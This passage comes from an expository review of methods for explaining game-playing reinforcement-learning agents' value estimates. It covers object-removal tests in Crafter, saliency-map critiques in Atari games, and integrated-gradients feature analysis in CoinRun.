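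The plant test has two versions of each state, one with a ripe plant in front of the agent and one with an unripe plant. The critic gave the ripe version a higher value in all but 13 of the 1,883 states. The average difference was 0.652, which can be roughly checked against the rules. Eating a plant for the first time gives a reward of 1, so if the agent were certain to eat the unripe plant $k$ steps later, the difference should be about $1 - 0.99^k$. This equals 0.652 when $k$ is 105. Hafner describes the wait between planting and harvest as many hundred steps, and a wait of 300 steps would give a difference of 0.95.

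The critic's figure could still be reasonable. The unripe plant may already be partly grown, which would shorten the wait. Eating a plant also leaves nothing in the inventory, so the critic's input doesn't show whether the agent has already received the reward, and the estimate should include some chance that eating the plant gives no reward. It's hard to say whether 0.652 is too low without playing on from these states.

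### Water and food

The tests for water and food are the most demanding, because they compare contributions with one another. Naderi and colleagues took the first state in each episode that came exactly five steps before the agent's drink level rose and had water in view. They set health to 2 or 9 and drink to 0 or 9, and either kept the water or replaced it with grass. This gives eight versions of each state. The removal contribution of the water at health $h$ and drink level $r$ is

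$$\Delta(h,r) = V(h,r,\text{water}) - V(h,r,\text{no water}).$$

The expected ordering is

$$\Delta(2,0) > \max\{0,\ \Delta(2,9),\ \Delta(9,0),\ \Delta(9,9)\}.$$

Water should raise the estimate when the agent is thirsty and close to death, and should raise it more than in any of the other three conditions. The food test is the same except that it uses cows and the food level.

Naderi and colleagues also report parts of the test separately:

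| For an agent with low health and an empty level | Water | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| The object raises the estimate | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| It adds more than when the level is full | 98.47% | 99.82% |
| It adds more than when health is full | 85.63% | 83.53% |

The critic almost always values water more when the agent is thirsty. Most failures of the full test come from the comparison between low and full health, where the rules are less clear. When the agent has nothing left to collect, only changes in health matter. At full health, it eventually loses nine health points, worth 0.9, if it runs out of water. At a health of 2, it loses only two points, worth 0.2, but finding water lets it regain seven, worth 0.7. The water is therefore worth 0.9 in both cases before discounting, and there's no obvious reason for it to be worth more at low health.

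An agent with many achievements still ahead loses much more by dying, so low health should make water more valuable to it. The first drink in an episode usually comes early, so the expected ordering is probably right for most of the sampled states. I would therefore attribute most, but not all, of these failures to the critic.

### Why possessions lower the estimate

The critic's estimates are high at the start of an episode, fall quickly as the agent completes achievements, and stay near zero for most of the rest. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues show, the agent had almost everything except a diamond by step 300, and the estimate stayed very low until the agent found one at step 610.

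The fall makes sense because each achievement is rewarded only once, and Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic uses the inventory to track which achievements the agent has already earned. When they added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn to an empty inventory, without changing the rest of the state, the estimate generally went down.

They then tested this on all 10,000 episodes. From each episode they took one state a fifth of the way through and another four fifths through (steps 126 and 504 in an episode of median length). They swapped the 12 inventory entries between the two states and left everything else unchanged, including health and terrain. The late inventory lowered the estimate in both states in 8,906 episodes. In 100 of the other episodes the two inventories were identical, so swapping them could not change the estimate. Excluding those 100, the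 rate is 89.96 per cent.

This is good evidence that the inventory as a whole indicates progress. It doesn't show how much each item matters, because the swap changes all of them together. The inventory is also an incomplete record of progress. A diamond stays in it, but a sapling leaves it when the agent plants it, and defeating a zombie adds nothing.

Naderi and colleagues report one case in which the inventory effect seems to override a rule. The critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to a state with stone and no pickaxe. They would expect stone to be worth more to an agent that has a wood pickaxe, because the agent needs one to mine stone. They see this as a limit of their method for common materials and warn more generally that the inventory effect can distort estimates when other parts of the state matter more.

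However, the stone result may not be a distortion. The calculation in the previous section showed that an agent without a wood pickaxe can still earn the reward for making one, and that this reward can outweigh the few steps it takes. An agent that already has a pickaxe has often also mined its first stone, in which case more stone earns nothing by itself. The rule about what the agent can mine is correct, but it doesn't determine which state has the higher expected return.

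### Deaths in lava

Overall, 69 per cent of episodes ended in lava. The share was 78.0 per cent in episodes where the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2 per cent in the others, as one would expect if the agent has less reason to keep playing when less reward remains. In 99.2 per cent of cases, the agent had food, water or energy at 2 or below just before entering the lava, so it would probably soon have started losing health. Its health was still full in 57.2 per cent of cases.

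Naderi and colleagues call states with a negative estimate "depressed" and compare the agent to people who lose their sense of purpose. The rewards are enough to explain the behaviour, since the agent loses health points when it starves, and lava carries no penalty in this version of the game.

The evidence from the critic is weaker than the evidence from behaviour. The critic's estimate was usually negative just before the agent entered lava, but late estimates are close to zero, and many other late states may also have negative estimates. Comparing these estimates with those from late states in which the agent stayed away from lava would help. Replacing the lava with an ordinary tile and checking whether the estimate falls would be even better, because it would measure lava's removal contribution directly.

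The result may also depend on how Craftax-Classic handles lava. In Hafner's account of the original game, falling into lava is one way health can reach zero, and the reward includes a penalty for each lost health point. On that account, an agent at full health would lose 0.9 in reward immediately. Slow starvation would take away the same 0.9 over later steps, where discounting reduces the penalty, so lava would be worse. *Craftax* lists differences between the two versions in creatures and map generation, but none involving lava.

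The second agent, which Naderi and colleagues trained with a penalty of −2 for dying, probably avoided lava because of the penalty. Its greater success with diamonds and plants could have come partly from a difference in learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Training usually reduces the learning rate to zero. The second agent completed this reduction within its 10 billion steps, but the main agent was only a tenth of the way through a run of 100 billion, so its learning rate was still high. *Craftax* reports that scores rose towards the end of runs of both 1 billion and 10 billion steps, and attributes this to the falling learning rate. If the main agent was the one without the penalty in this comparison, the same effect may explain some of the second agent's advantage.

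### One training run, one step from the reward

All the success rates come from a single training run. Naderi and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals, such as 94.92 to 96.27 per cent for the diamond test, but these cover only the variation between samples of episodes from the same agent. An agent trained the same way from a different random seed might score 85 per cent, or 99. Craftax-Classic is fast, so training several more agents would take fairly little time.

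The choice of states also makes the collectability tests easier. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the agent is one action away from a reward of 1. A critic that detects this situation may still estimate the wrong value for a diamond across a lake, or for a diamond when the agent still has to find iron. The states also come only from successful episodes, so they leave out any diamond that the agent saw but failed to reach.

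The replacements matter less here, although none is neutral. An agent in front of a diamond has almost certainly mined stone before, so the stone that replaces the diamond is worth little to it. Replacing water with grass is more of a problem because it opens new routes. If these routes are useful, the comparison understates what the water is worth, which may explain some of the water test's failures.

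A correct ranking is also weak evidence that the values are the right size. A critic can pass the diamond test whether it values a diamond at 0.01 or at 1. It can also rank large differences well and small ones poorly. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports an example from a different kind of agent, whose critic compared the states that followed different actions. The researchers estimated each action's chance of success from three continuations, and judged against those estimates, the critic ordered 57 per cent of 195 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53 per cent, close to chance, on the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps between its values, and 71 per cent on the quarter with the largest gaps. Three continuations give a very noisy estimate, so the true accuracy may be higher. The Crafter tests mostly concern large gaps, like that between a reward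 on the next step and no reward.

Crafter would be a good environment for checking the sizes of the contributions. From each of 100 states, a researcher could play on 1,000 times with the diamond and 1,000 times without it. At the training speed reported for Craftax-Classic, this would take about eight minutes, assuming that each playthrough lasts as long as an average episode. The difference in average return would be the diamond's reference contribution in each state, and the critic's removal contribution should be close to it. The same experiment would settle whether the doubtful orderings for iron and stone are right.

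The paper is a preprint and contains at least one mistake. Its conclusion says the critic learned that coal requires a stone pickaxe, but the table of requirements in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) lists only a wood pickaxe for coal, and the test that Naderi and colleagues describe concerns iron. The mistake doesn't affect the numbers, but it suggests that the text still needs checking.

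### Signs and sentences in Ms. Pac-Man

In 2020, *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* had already set out the expected sign of each object type's contribution for a value-based agent in Ms. Pac-Man. In the usual order of subtraction, dots, pellets, cherries and edible ghosts should raise the Q-value of the chosen action, and dangerous ghosts should lower it. These signs are the same in every state, regardless of an object's distance or whether a pellet delays something better.

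The paper uses these signs to turn contributions into sentences. A program first reverses the sign where necessary, so that a positive number always means the object has the expected effect. It considers only objects within a certain distance of Ms. Pac-Man and keeps up to four with the highest positive numbers. It then checks whether her move takes her toward or away from each object. Approaching food and leaving a ghost count as reasons for the move, while approaching a ghost and leaving food count as results of it. Finally, the program fills in a template. In one of the resulting sentences, the agent moves up to eat a dot and, as a result, is approaching two ghosts.

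The program produces no sentence when it finds no reason among the objects. This happened often, and fewer than a quarter of the frames in each episode were suitable. That fraction doesn't measure how often the contributions had the expected sign, because a frame can also fail when no object is close enough or when the move doesn't fit any object. The paper doesn't count how often the signs were as expected, so we can't tell from it how well the contributions match the rules.

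The sentences can't show this either. An object with the wrong sign gets a negative number in the first step, and the program drops it in the next. If the network's estimate *rose* because of a dangerous ghost in the next square, the program would leave the ghost out and explain the move by a nearby dot, so the explanation would still sound sensible.

To cover the remaining frames, the researchers trained a neural network on 19,419 of the program's sentences, with the game images and object maps as input. The network could produce a sentence for any frame, but it learned only from examples that had passed the same filter. It could also get the move wrong. In one published example, the rule-based program's sentence has Ms. Pac-Man moving up, while the network's sentence for the same frame has her moving left.

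Participants rated the sentences slightly higher than the object maps on a seven-point scale of how well an explanation fitted the current move. The rule-based sentences averaged 5.11 and the maps 4.89. In a separate group, the network's sentences averaged 5.08 and the maps 4.93. Participants saw each sentence together with the screen and the map, so the ratings measure what the sentence adds to the map, not whether it is true of the network.

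### Where a value network attends

Some recent agents divide the picture into objects by design, which might seem to make removal unnecessary. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that learns to split each image into a small set of *slots*, ideally one per object. Its policy and critic are separate networks that each use *attention*, which assigns every slot a weight and combines the slots accordingly. STICA also estimates a score between 0 and 1 for each slot's relevance and reduces the weight of slots with low scores.

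Nishimoto and Matsubara tested the agent in simulated rooms where it has to reach a green cylinder or press a green button among obstacles and other buttons. Their pictures of the attention weights show the critic attending only to the rewarded target. The policy network also gives some weight to other objects, which it needs for steering. When they removed the relevance scores, both networks spread their attention over many objects.

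This roughly agrees with the rules of the task. Nishimoto and Matsubara evaluated the agent on reward alone and ignored the collision penalties that the benchmark records separately. An obstacle therefore matters mainly because it slows the agent down, so its contribution should be small compared with the target's. But the contribution shouldn't be exactly zero if the obstacle forces a detour, and a picture of attention weights can't show whether the critic's value estimate reflects the detour.

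Attention weights are not contributions, because they have no sign. In simplified form, an attention layer computes

$$\sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of slot $k$ and $v_k$ is the information that the slot passes on. Whether an object raises or lowers the estimate depends on $v_k$ and on the layers that follow, and the weights contain neither. They also leave out indirect effects. In STICA, slots exchange information with one another, so an obstacle could change what the target's slot passes on while its own weight in the final estimate stays near zero.

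Suppose a critic for Ms. Pac-Man gave attention weights of 0.5 each to a cherry that passes on +8 and a ghost that passes on −6. Its estimate would be $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 1$. With the ghost removed, all the weight would go to the cherry and the estimate would be 8, so the ghost's removal contribution is −7. The cherry's is +7 by the same calculation, but a map of the attention weights would show the same weight for both objects.

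## When a contribution looks wrong, is the fault in the agent or in the method?

Suppose a method reports that a dangerous ghost in the next square raises the value estimate by 3, although the rules of Ms. Pac-Man suggest that it should lower the estimate. Sometimes the agent has learned the wrong thing about ghosts, but the same number can arise in at least three other ways.

| Explanation | How it could produce +3 for the ghost | Check |
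|---|---|---|
| The agent learned something false | Ghosts in training were often near power pellets, so the network treats a ghost as a sign of points to come | Play on many times with the ghost and without it, and compare the average returns |
| The method produced an artefact | The patch of paint over the ghost looks like a wall, and a blocked corridor lowers the estimate | Use a different replacement, or delete the ghost from the game instead of the picture |
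| The analyst misread the rules | A power pellet is one step away, so the agent can soon eat the ghost | Work out the expected contribution again from the training rewards, the discount factor and the agent's policy |
| The analyst misread the map | The program subtracts in the opposite order, so +3 means that the ghost lowers the estimate | Check which output the method measures and in which order it subtracts, then test a prediction based on the interpretation |

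Playing on from the state also helps to show whether the agent or the analyst is mistaken. If the average return is higher with the ghost than without it, the network is right and the analyst's expectation was wrong. If the return is lower with the ghost, and the +3 remains after a change of replacement, the agent has probably learned something false. The order of subtraction and the replacement are worth checking first, because those checks take minutes and playing on can take thousands of games.

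### Artefacts of the method

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested whether perturbation-based saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They trained deep Q-networks on four Atari games, then replaced the learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. If a map looks much the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the agent learned.

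Huber and colleagues tested five methods, and most passed. The blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* did worse because its maps depended only weakly on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. They found the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Painting black circles instead of blurring made little difference, but measuring the change for only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. A removal contribution concerns a single output, so it avoids this fault.

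They also tested how much the replacement matters. Their program covered the whole screen and then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the Q-value should recover early, which gives the map a high score. In Ms. Pac-Man, a map made by sliding a black patch across the screen scored 3.08 when the program covered the screen in black, while a random ranking scored 0.53. When the program covered the screen with random noise, the map scored 0.54 and the random ranking 0.85. A map made with grey patches scored 2.98 on noise but fell to about the level of a random ranking on black. The scores varied widely from one screen to another, but the reversal is still striking because the agent and the game were the same throughout.

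If a contribution appears with only one replacement, the replacement is the likely cause. Agreement between two replacements makes an artefact less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, the network could respond to both black and grey patches as if they were walls.

### Mistaken expectations

The Ms. Pac-Man agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* show how an analyst can misread the rules. The maps of several partly trained agents highlighted corridors already cleared of dots, apparently because these indicated where Ms. Pac-Man was. The maps didn't highlight the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the rewards and notice that being caught carried no penalty.

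The researchers had expected a penalty that didn't exist, but the agents were also partly at fault. They never reached human scores, and they had failed to learn that ghosts still made them miss later dots.

Likewise, a tool in Crafter can correctly lower the value estimate, because each achievement is rewarded only once. Setting the expected sign in advance, as Naderi and colleagues did with their expected orderings, makes it harder to excuse the agent afterwards.

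### Untested stories about maps

Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers interpret saliency maps by reviewing 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient maps, blurring, object maps or attention maps. Eleven of these papers used maps to make a total of 46 claims about what an agent was doing. In all 46, the researchers took a highlighted area to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with a further experiment.

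Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It isn't clear what observation would show instead that the agent had understood the diver correctly and shot at it anyway.

The three tested claims show that a test can be simple. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent passed it without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. In Seaquest, researchers suspected that the agent didn't understand the danger of low oxygen, so they let it play several games and found that it died mostly of suffocation.

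Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the same form:

$$\{\text{objects } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

*Salient* means that the map highlights the objects, and $R$ is a representation, such as "where the nearest enemy is". The form is useful because each part can be false while the others are true. For example, an agent may respond to enemies without having learned how far away they are, or it may have learned the distance and still fail to avoid them.

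For a value estimate, the last part can be a pattern in the estimates instead of a behaviour. For example, a researcher might see that the ghost has a negative contribution and infer that the critic has learned how close the ghost is. If so, the contribution should shrink as the ghost moves away, which the researcher can test by moving the ghost.

### Three kinds of edit

Testing a claim means changing something, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change according to what they affect.

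| Kind of intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the Breakout screen from left to right |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

The term "fat-hand", from causal modelling, describes an edit that unintentionally changes other things that matter, like a thumb that presses two keys at once. For example, moving the player away from an enemy also changes which dots are nearby and which corridors are open.

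Most saliency maps rely on distortions. Painting over a ghost is normally a distortion too, although Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that object saliency maps may sometimes make the other kinds of change. Deleting the ghost from the game state can still be fat-handed, meaning that it also changes something else, as replacing water with grass does in Crafter.

A semantics-preserving edit can show whether a contribution stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Breakout, for instance, is nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored screen should have nearly the same value as the original. Such an edit can't measure the contribution, because it leaves the relevant object in place.

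### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They used A2C agents in the editable Toybox games and produced gradient, blurring and object maps for each test.

In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks. The agent's map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and was aiming the ball at it.

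If the bright area on the saliency map shows that the agent is responding to the tunnel through the bricks, it should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways and made new maps. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and the paddle to the far left, but the bright area still didn't follow the tunnel. Even when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the map was not a mirror image of the original.

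This is good evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it isn't evidence that the original map was wrong. An agent that always digs in the same place has little reason to learn about tunnels elsewhere, and its network may respond to a gap in that one place. In that case the map was accurate, and the mistake was to generalise from one tunnel to all of them.

### The score in Amidar

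In Amidar, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps marked the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, which is odd, because a person playing Amidar has no need to look at the score. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using it as a guide to its route. They altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
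- changing it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each alteration. The agent earned less reward under every alteration, usually because it died early, though the size of the drop varied. Yet the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and even the highest correlation accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation.

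The paper describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The contradiction matters less because the calculation appears to treat 1,000 successive steps as independent observations, which they are not. Also, when an agent died, the researchers kept its last reward for the remaining steps and set the saliency to zero. An early death therefore changed both numbers, which could by itself have produced a small correlation.

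The weak correlations show that how brightly the score appears on the map doesn't predict how much a given alteration will hurt the agent. But the score does affect the agent, as the map suggested, which is quite surprising. Altering the score made the agent play worse. The map couldn't show how the agent uses the score. If the agent used it as a clock, a score that never changes should be about as harmful as a random one, but Atrey and colleagues single out the scores that jumped around as the ones that degraded its play. Perhaps the sudden changes disturbed the agent more than the missing information did.

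### The distance of enemies

The last claim was also about Amidar. Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the maps than enemies farther away, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them.

Atrey and colleagues first measured how each enemy's saliency varied with its distance from the player in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Object maps showed no consistent pattern across the five enemies. One became less salient with distance (a correlation of −0.275), one became slightly more salient (0.119), and the other three showed no significant relationship. The researchers then moved salient enemies closer to the player and further away. This had almost no effect on object saliency, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039, none of them significant.

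The blurring maps gave a different result, which the main text doesn't discuss. In ordinary play, all five enemies became less salient with distance, with correlations from −0.191 to −0.320, so the researchers' first impression was correct for these maps. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, with only one enemy still showing a significant effect, and a weak one. Enemies may have been more salient at close range because of something else that tends to happen when they are close, such as the player being in a certain part of the maze.

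A flat response to distance may be a true finding about the agent. Enemies in the original Amidar appear to follow fixed routes, so an agent can survive by learning a safe path and its timing, without checking where the enemies are. If this agent did so, its map should stay the same when an enemy moves. One could test this by putting an enemy in the agent's path and letting the game continue. If the agent walks straight into the enemy, the map correctly showed that the agent ignores enemy positions.

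The measure of distance was also crude. Atrey and colleagues added the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and the enemy, but characters in Amidar can only move along the passages. An enemy across a wall may be close by this measure but take a long time to arrive, so even a very careful player would respond more to some distant enemies than to some near ones.

### Are the maps only exploratory?

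Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't by themselves explain an agent's behaviour. This seems right for the claims in their survey. A heat map can't show whether an agent is aiming at tunnels or responding to a gap in one particular place, and people tend to choose the more impressive explanation.

The experiments are too narrow to show how often saliency maps mislead people, because they cover one training algorithm and two games, and the researchers picked the claims by watching for behaviour that was unusual, interesting or already well known. The saliency figures are averages over rectangular boxes, so they mix each object with its surroundings. Atrey and colleagues also define saliency by changes in the network's outputs generally, including the scores that determine an A2C agent's actions. A critic in the same network could respond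 to an enemy's distance even if the choice of action did not.

Their criticism applies to removal contributions in a more limited way. If the estimate fell by 3 when the program deleted the ghost, that is a measurement, and it holds for that network and that edit without further experiments. The claim that the critic represents ghosts as dangerous does need further testing, because it implies that the contribution should change when the ghost becomes edible, moves away or gets stuck behind a wall.

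### Tests that edit the game

Much of the later work does check, and several tools now make it easier to edit the game. *HackAtari* (2024) builds on OCAtari, the tool that reads objects from a game's memory. HackAtari originally offered 50 variations of 16 Atari games, and a year later *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

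Their main example is Pong. Maps of trained PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which are the objects you would expect a good player to watch. But the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and the agents were using that paddle to estimate the ball's height. They play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which shouldn't affect an agent that tracks the ball itself. The maps had correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but viewers had assumed the wrong reason for it. Neither this misreading nor the agents' shortcut was visible until someone edited the game.

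An edited game might be harder, so a lower score wouldn't necessarily show that the agent had learned anything false. To check this, Blüml and colleagues asked more than 120 people to play. Each person practised one game, played it for 15 minutes, and then played an edited version for another 15. People did better on the edited version in 13 of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, the algorithm that coped best among those trained on pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. But people did noticeably worse in Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed, so an agent's drop there is weaker evidence of a shortcut. These results are all game scores, but a researcher could run a critic on the same edited states and compare its estimates.

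*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* responds to Atrey and colleagues by pairing each saliency map with a test of behaviour. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, a related method, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display or the wall made no measurable difference to any of them. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks, so it probably wasn't an artefact of one method. Recolouring is still only a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' sense, because it changes the picture but not the game. It shows that the agents depended on how the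 bricks looked, but not what they had learned about bricks.

The maps indicated that agents trained on a two-ball version of Pong kept responding to the second ball, which earned nothing. This could have been an artefact, since the two balls look alike. To check, the researchers ran 20 agents through 100 trials each in which the paddle could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the rewarded ball but sometimes chose the worthless one, so in this case the fault was in the agents. Swapping the colours didn't change their preferences.

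Naderi and colleagues also avoid painted patches by editing Crafter, but they don't continue the game from the edited states, so their tests can't show whether the agent or the expectation is wrong.

### A test with a known answer

All these checks are easier when the researcher knows the correct explanation beforehand. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* created such a case by adding a row of grey *hint pixels* to the top of the screen in three Atari games. Their brightness indicated the move that a strong agent would choose. The researchers trained one group of networks to copy the strong agent's moves with these hints on the screen. They trained a control group the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself.

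After three million frames, both groups of networks matched or exceeded human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But the maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the networks that had useful hints.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group. Without maps, 35.5 per cent thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4 per cent chose the agent reading the hints. With maps, 58.1 per cent chose the control agent and 25.8 per cent the other. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents a second time. But many students wrote that they had changed their minds because the hint-reading agent was looking at "the green dots", which suggests the maps did help.

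This test was easy in some ways, because the hints were in a separate part of the screen and gave the answer directly. A ghost standing on a dot next to a power pellet is much harder to separate from its surroundings. The networks also learned by copying moves rather than from reward, so the test supports maps of the policy but did not test maps of the value estimate.

A similar test for value estimates would be fairly simple to build. Suppose a designer adds a small icon that appears at random and always gives 5 points ten steps later, whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the icon should contribute $5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 4.5$ when it appears. The critic would be trained on many frames with the icon and many without it, so the game could draw the same scene both ways and the two estimates could be compared without using unfamiliar images. If the difference is far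 from 4.5, the critic has learned the wrong value. If it is close to 4.5 but painting over the icon gives a contribution of 2, the fault is in the painting-over method.

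## What do mismatches reveal about how the agent represents the game?

If neither the explanation method nor the game's rules explain a surprising contribution, the most likely cause is something the network has learned. But the size of the contribution doesn't show what the network has learned. A coin might contribute too little because the network often fails to detect it, or because the network detects it well but uses something else to predict reward.

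In 2020, researchers examined the inside of a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, to answer this question. The player runs right, past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava, to reach a coin at the end of the level. The agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. It had no memory and saw one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time. The shades of two small squares in the corner of the image indicated its speed. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the value estimate is in effect the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it will take.

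### Dividing the estimate inside the network

The researchers divided the value estimate among the numbers in one of the network's hidden layers instead of among pixels. Let $a = A(x)$ be the activations of that layer for the picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(a)$. The method, *integrated gradients*, starts with every activation at zero, raises them all in proportion to their actual values, and adds up how much each one changes the output on the way:

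$$\phi_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from zero to the actual activations. By the chain rule, the terms for all the activations at a given $\alpha$ add up to the rate at which $F(\alpha a)$ changes with $\alpha$. Integrating that rate gives the total change:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha = F(a) - F(0) = V(x) - F(0).$$

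Suppose one activation $c$ detects a chest, another, $k$, detects its key, and $F = 0.2 + 0.8ck$. When both are 1, the output is 1.0. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 0.8 for the chest and 0.8 for the key. These sum to 1.6, twice the 0.8 that the two activations together add to the output. Integrated gradients gives each of them $\int_0^1 0.8\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.4$, which sums to the correct 0.8. The researchers approximated the integral with ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$, which would give 0.44 each in this example, so the contributions they computed add up only approximately.

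$F(0)$ is the output when the whole layer is set to zero, which does not correspond to a situation in the game. The researchers found that it was of the same order of magnitude as the average estimate. A coin's contribution by this method is therefore not how much the estimate would fall if the coin were deleted from the level.

### From activations to coins and buzzsaws

The layer they used, the third of five convolutional layers, has 32 channels, each of which computes a number for every part of the picture. To find out which channels work together, the researchers ran a few thousand pictures through the network and arranged the contributions in a matrix $M$, with a row for each location in each picture and a column for each channel. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones,

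$$M \approx WH,$$

with no negative entries in either. Each row of $H$ is a *feature*, which here means a particular mixture of channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each feature at each location. Contributions can be negative, so the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts and gave them separate rows.

Most of the resulting features were close to single channels. The researchers labelled each feature by hand after looking at the parts of game images that activated it most strongly. In one published example with four features, the labels are buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and "agent or enemy moving right". Adding up the coin feature's contributions around a coin gives that coin's signed contribution.

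The labels are only approximate. The fourth feature in the example mixes the player with its enemies. A feature labeled "coin detector" also responded to the speed squares in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed. This may do little harm to the estimate, since coins never appear in that corner.

### When the sign is wrong and the network isn't

The features' contributions usually had the signs the rules suggest, positive for coins and negative for enemies. One exception was a picture in which the buzzsaw feature contributed positively at one location and negatively right beside it.

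The researchers' best guess was *collinearity*, meaning that some things occur together so regularly in training that the network can't learn their separate effects. For example, every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The researchers point out that a network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. A network that ignored the coin would fit the training levels equally well.

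| Points for the coin | Points for the wall | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

For the network in the second row, a good explanation method would report −1 for the wall, although nothing about the wall is bad for the player. The report would be accurate, and the network's estimates would also be accurate in every normal level. So a wrong sign doesn't have to mean a wrong estimate. The three networks differ only in levels that have a coin without a wall or a wall without a coin, and training contains none. (The inventory in Crafter is a looser case, because possessions usually accompany rewards that the agent has already earned.)

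### Objects that weren't there

To find errors, the researchers searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied. Two came from false detections that each lasted a single step. In one, the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. In the other, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the agent itself, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also in the picture, but the false detection caused most of the drop. Both errors were too brief to affect how the agent played.

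Removing objects one at a time would probably have missed the false coin, because someone listing objects according to the game's rules would have found no coin to remove and would not have listed a patch of background. Painting out the crouching agent might have revealed a large negative contribution, but not the reason for it.

The hidden-layer method also becomes less reliable in such moments. During the false buzzsaw detection, most features had substantial positive and negative contributions at the same time, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. In unusual pictures, a large part of the total was often not attributed to any feature. This weakness matters because an explanation is most useful when the estimate is clearly wrong.

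### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A label such as "buzzsaw" is an interpretation, and the researchers tested two of their labels by editing the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction of a feature among the 32 channels, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

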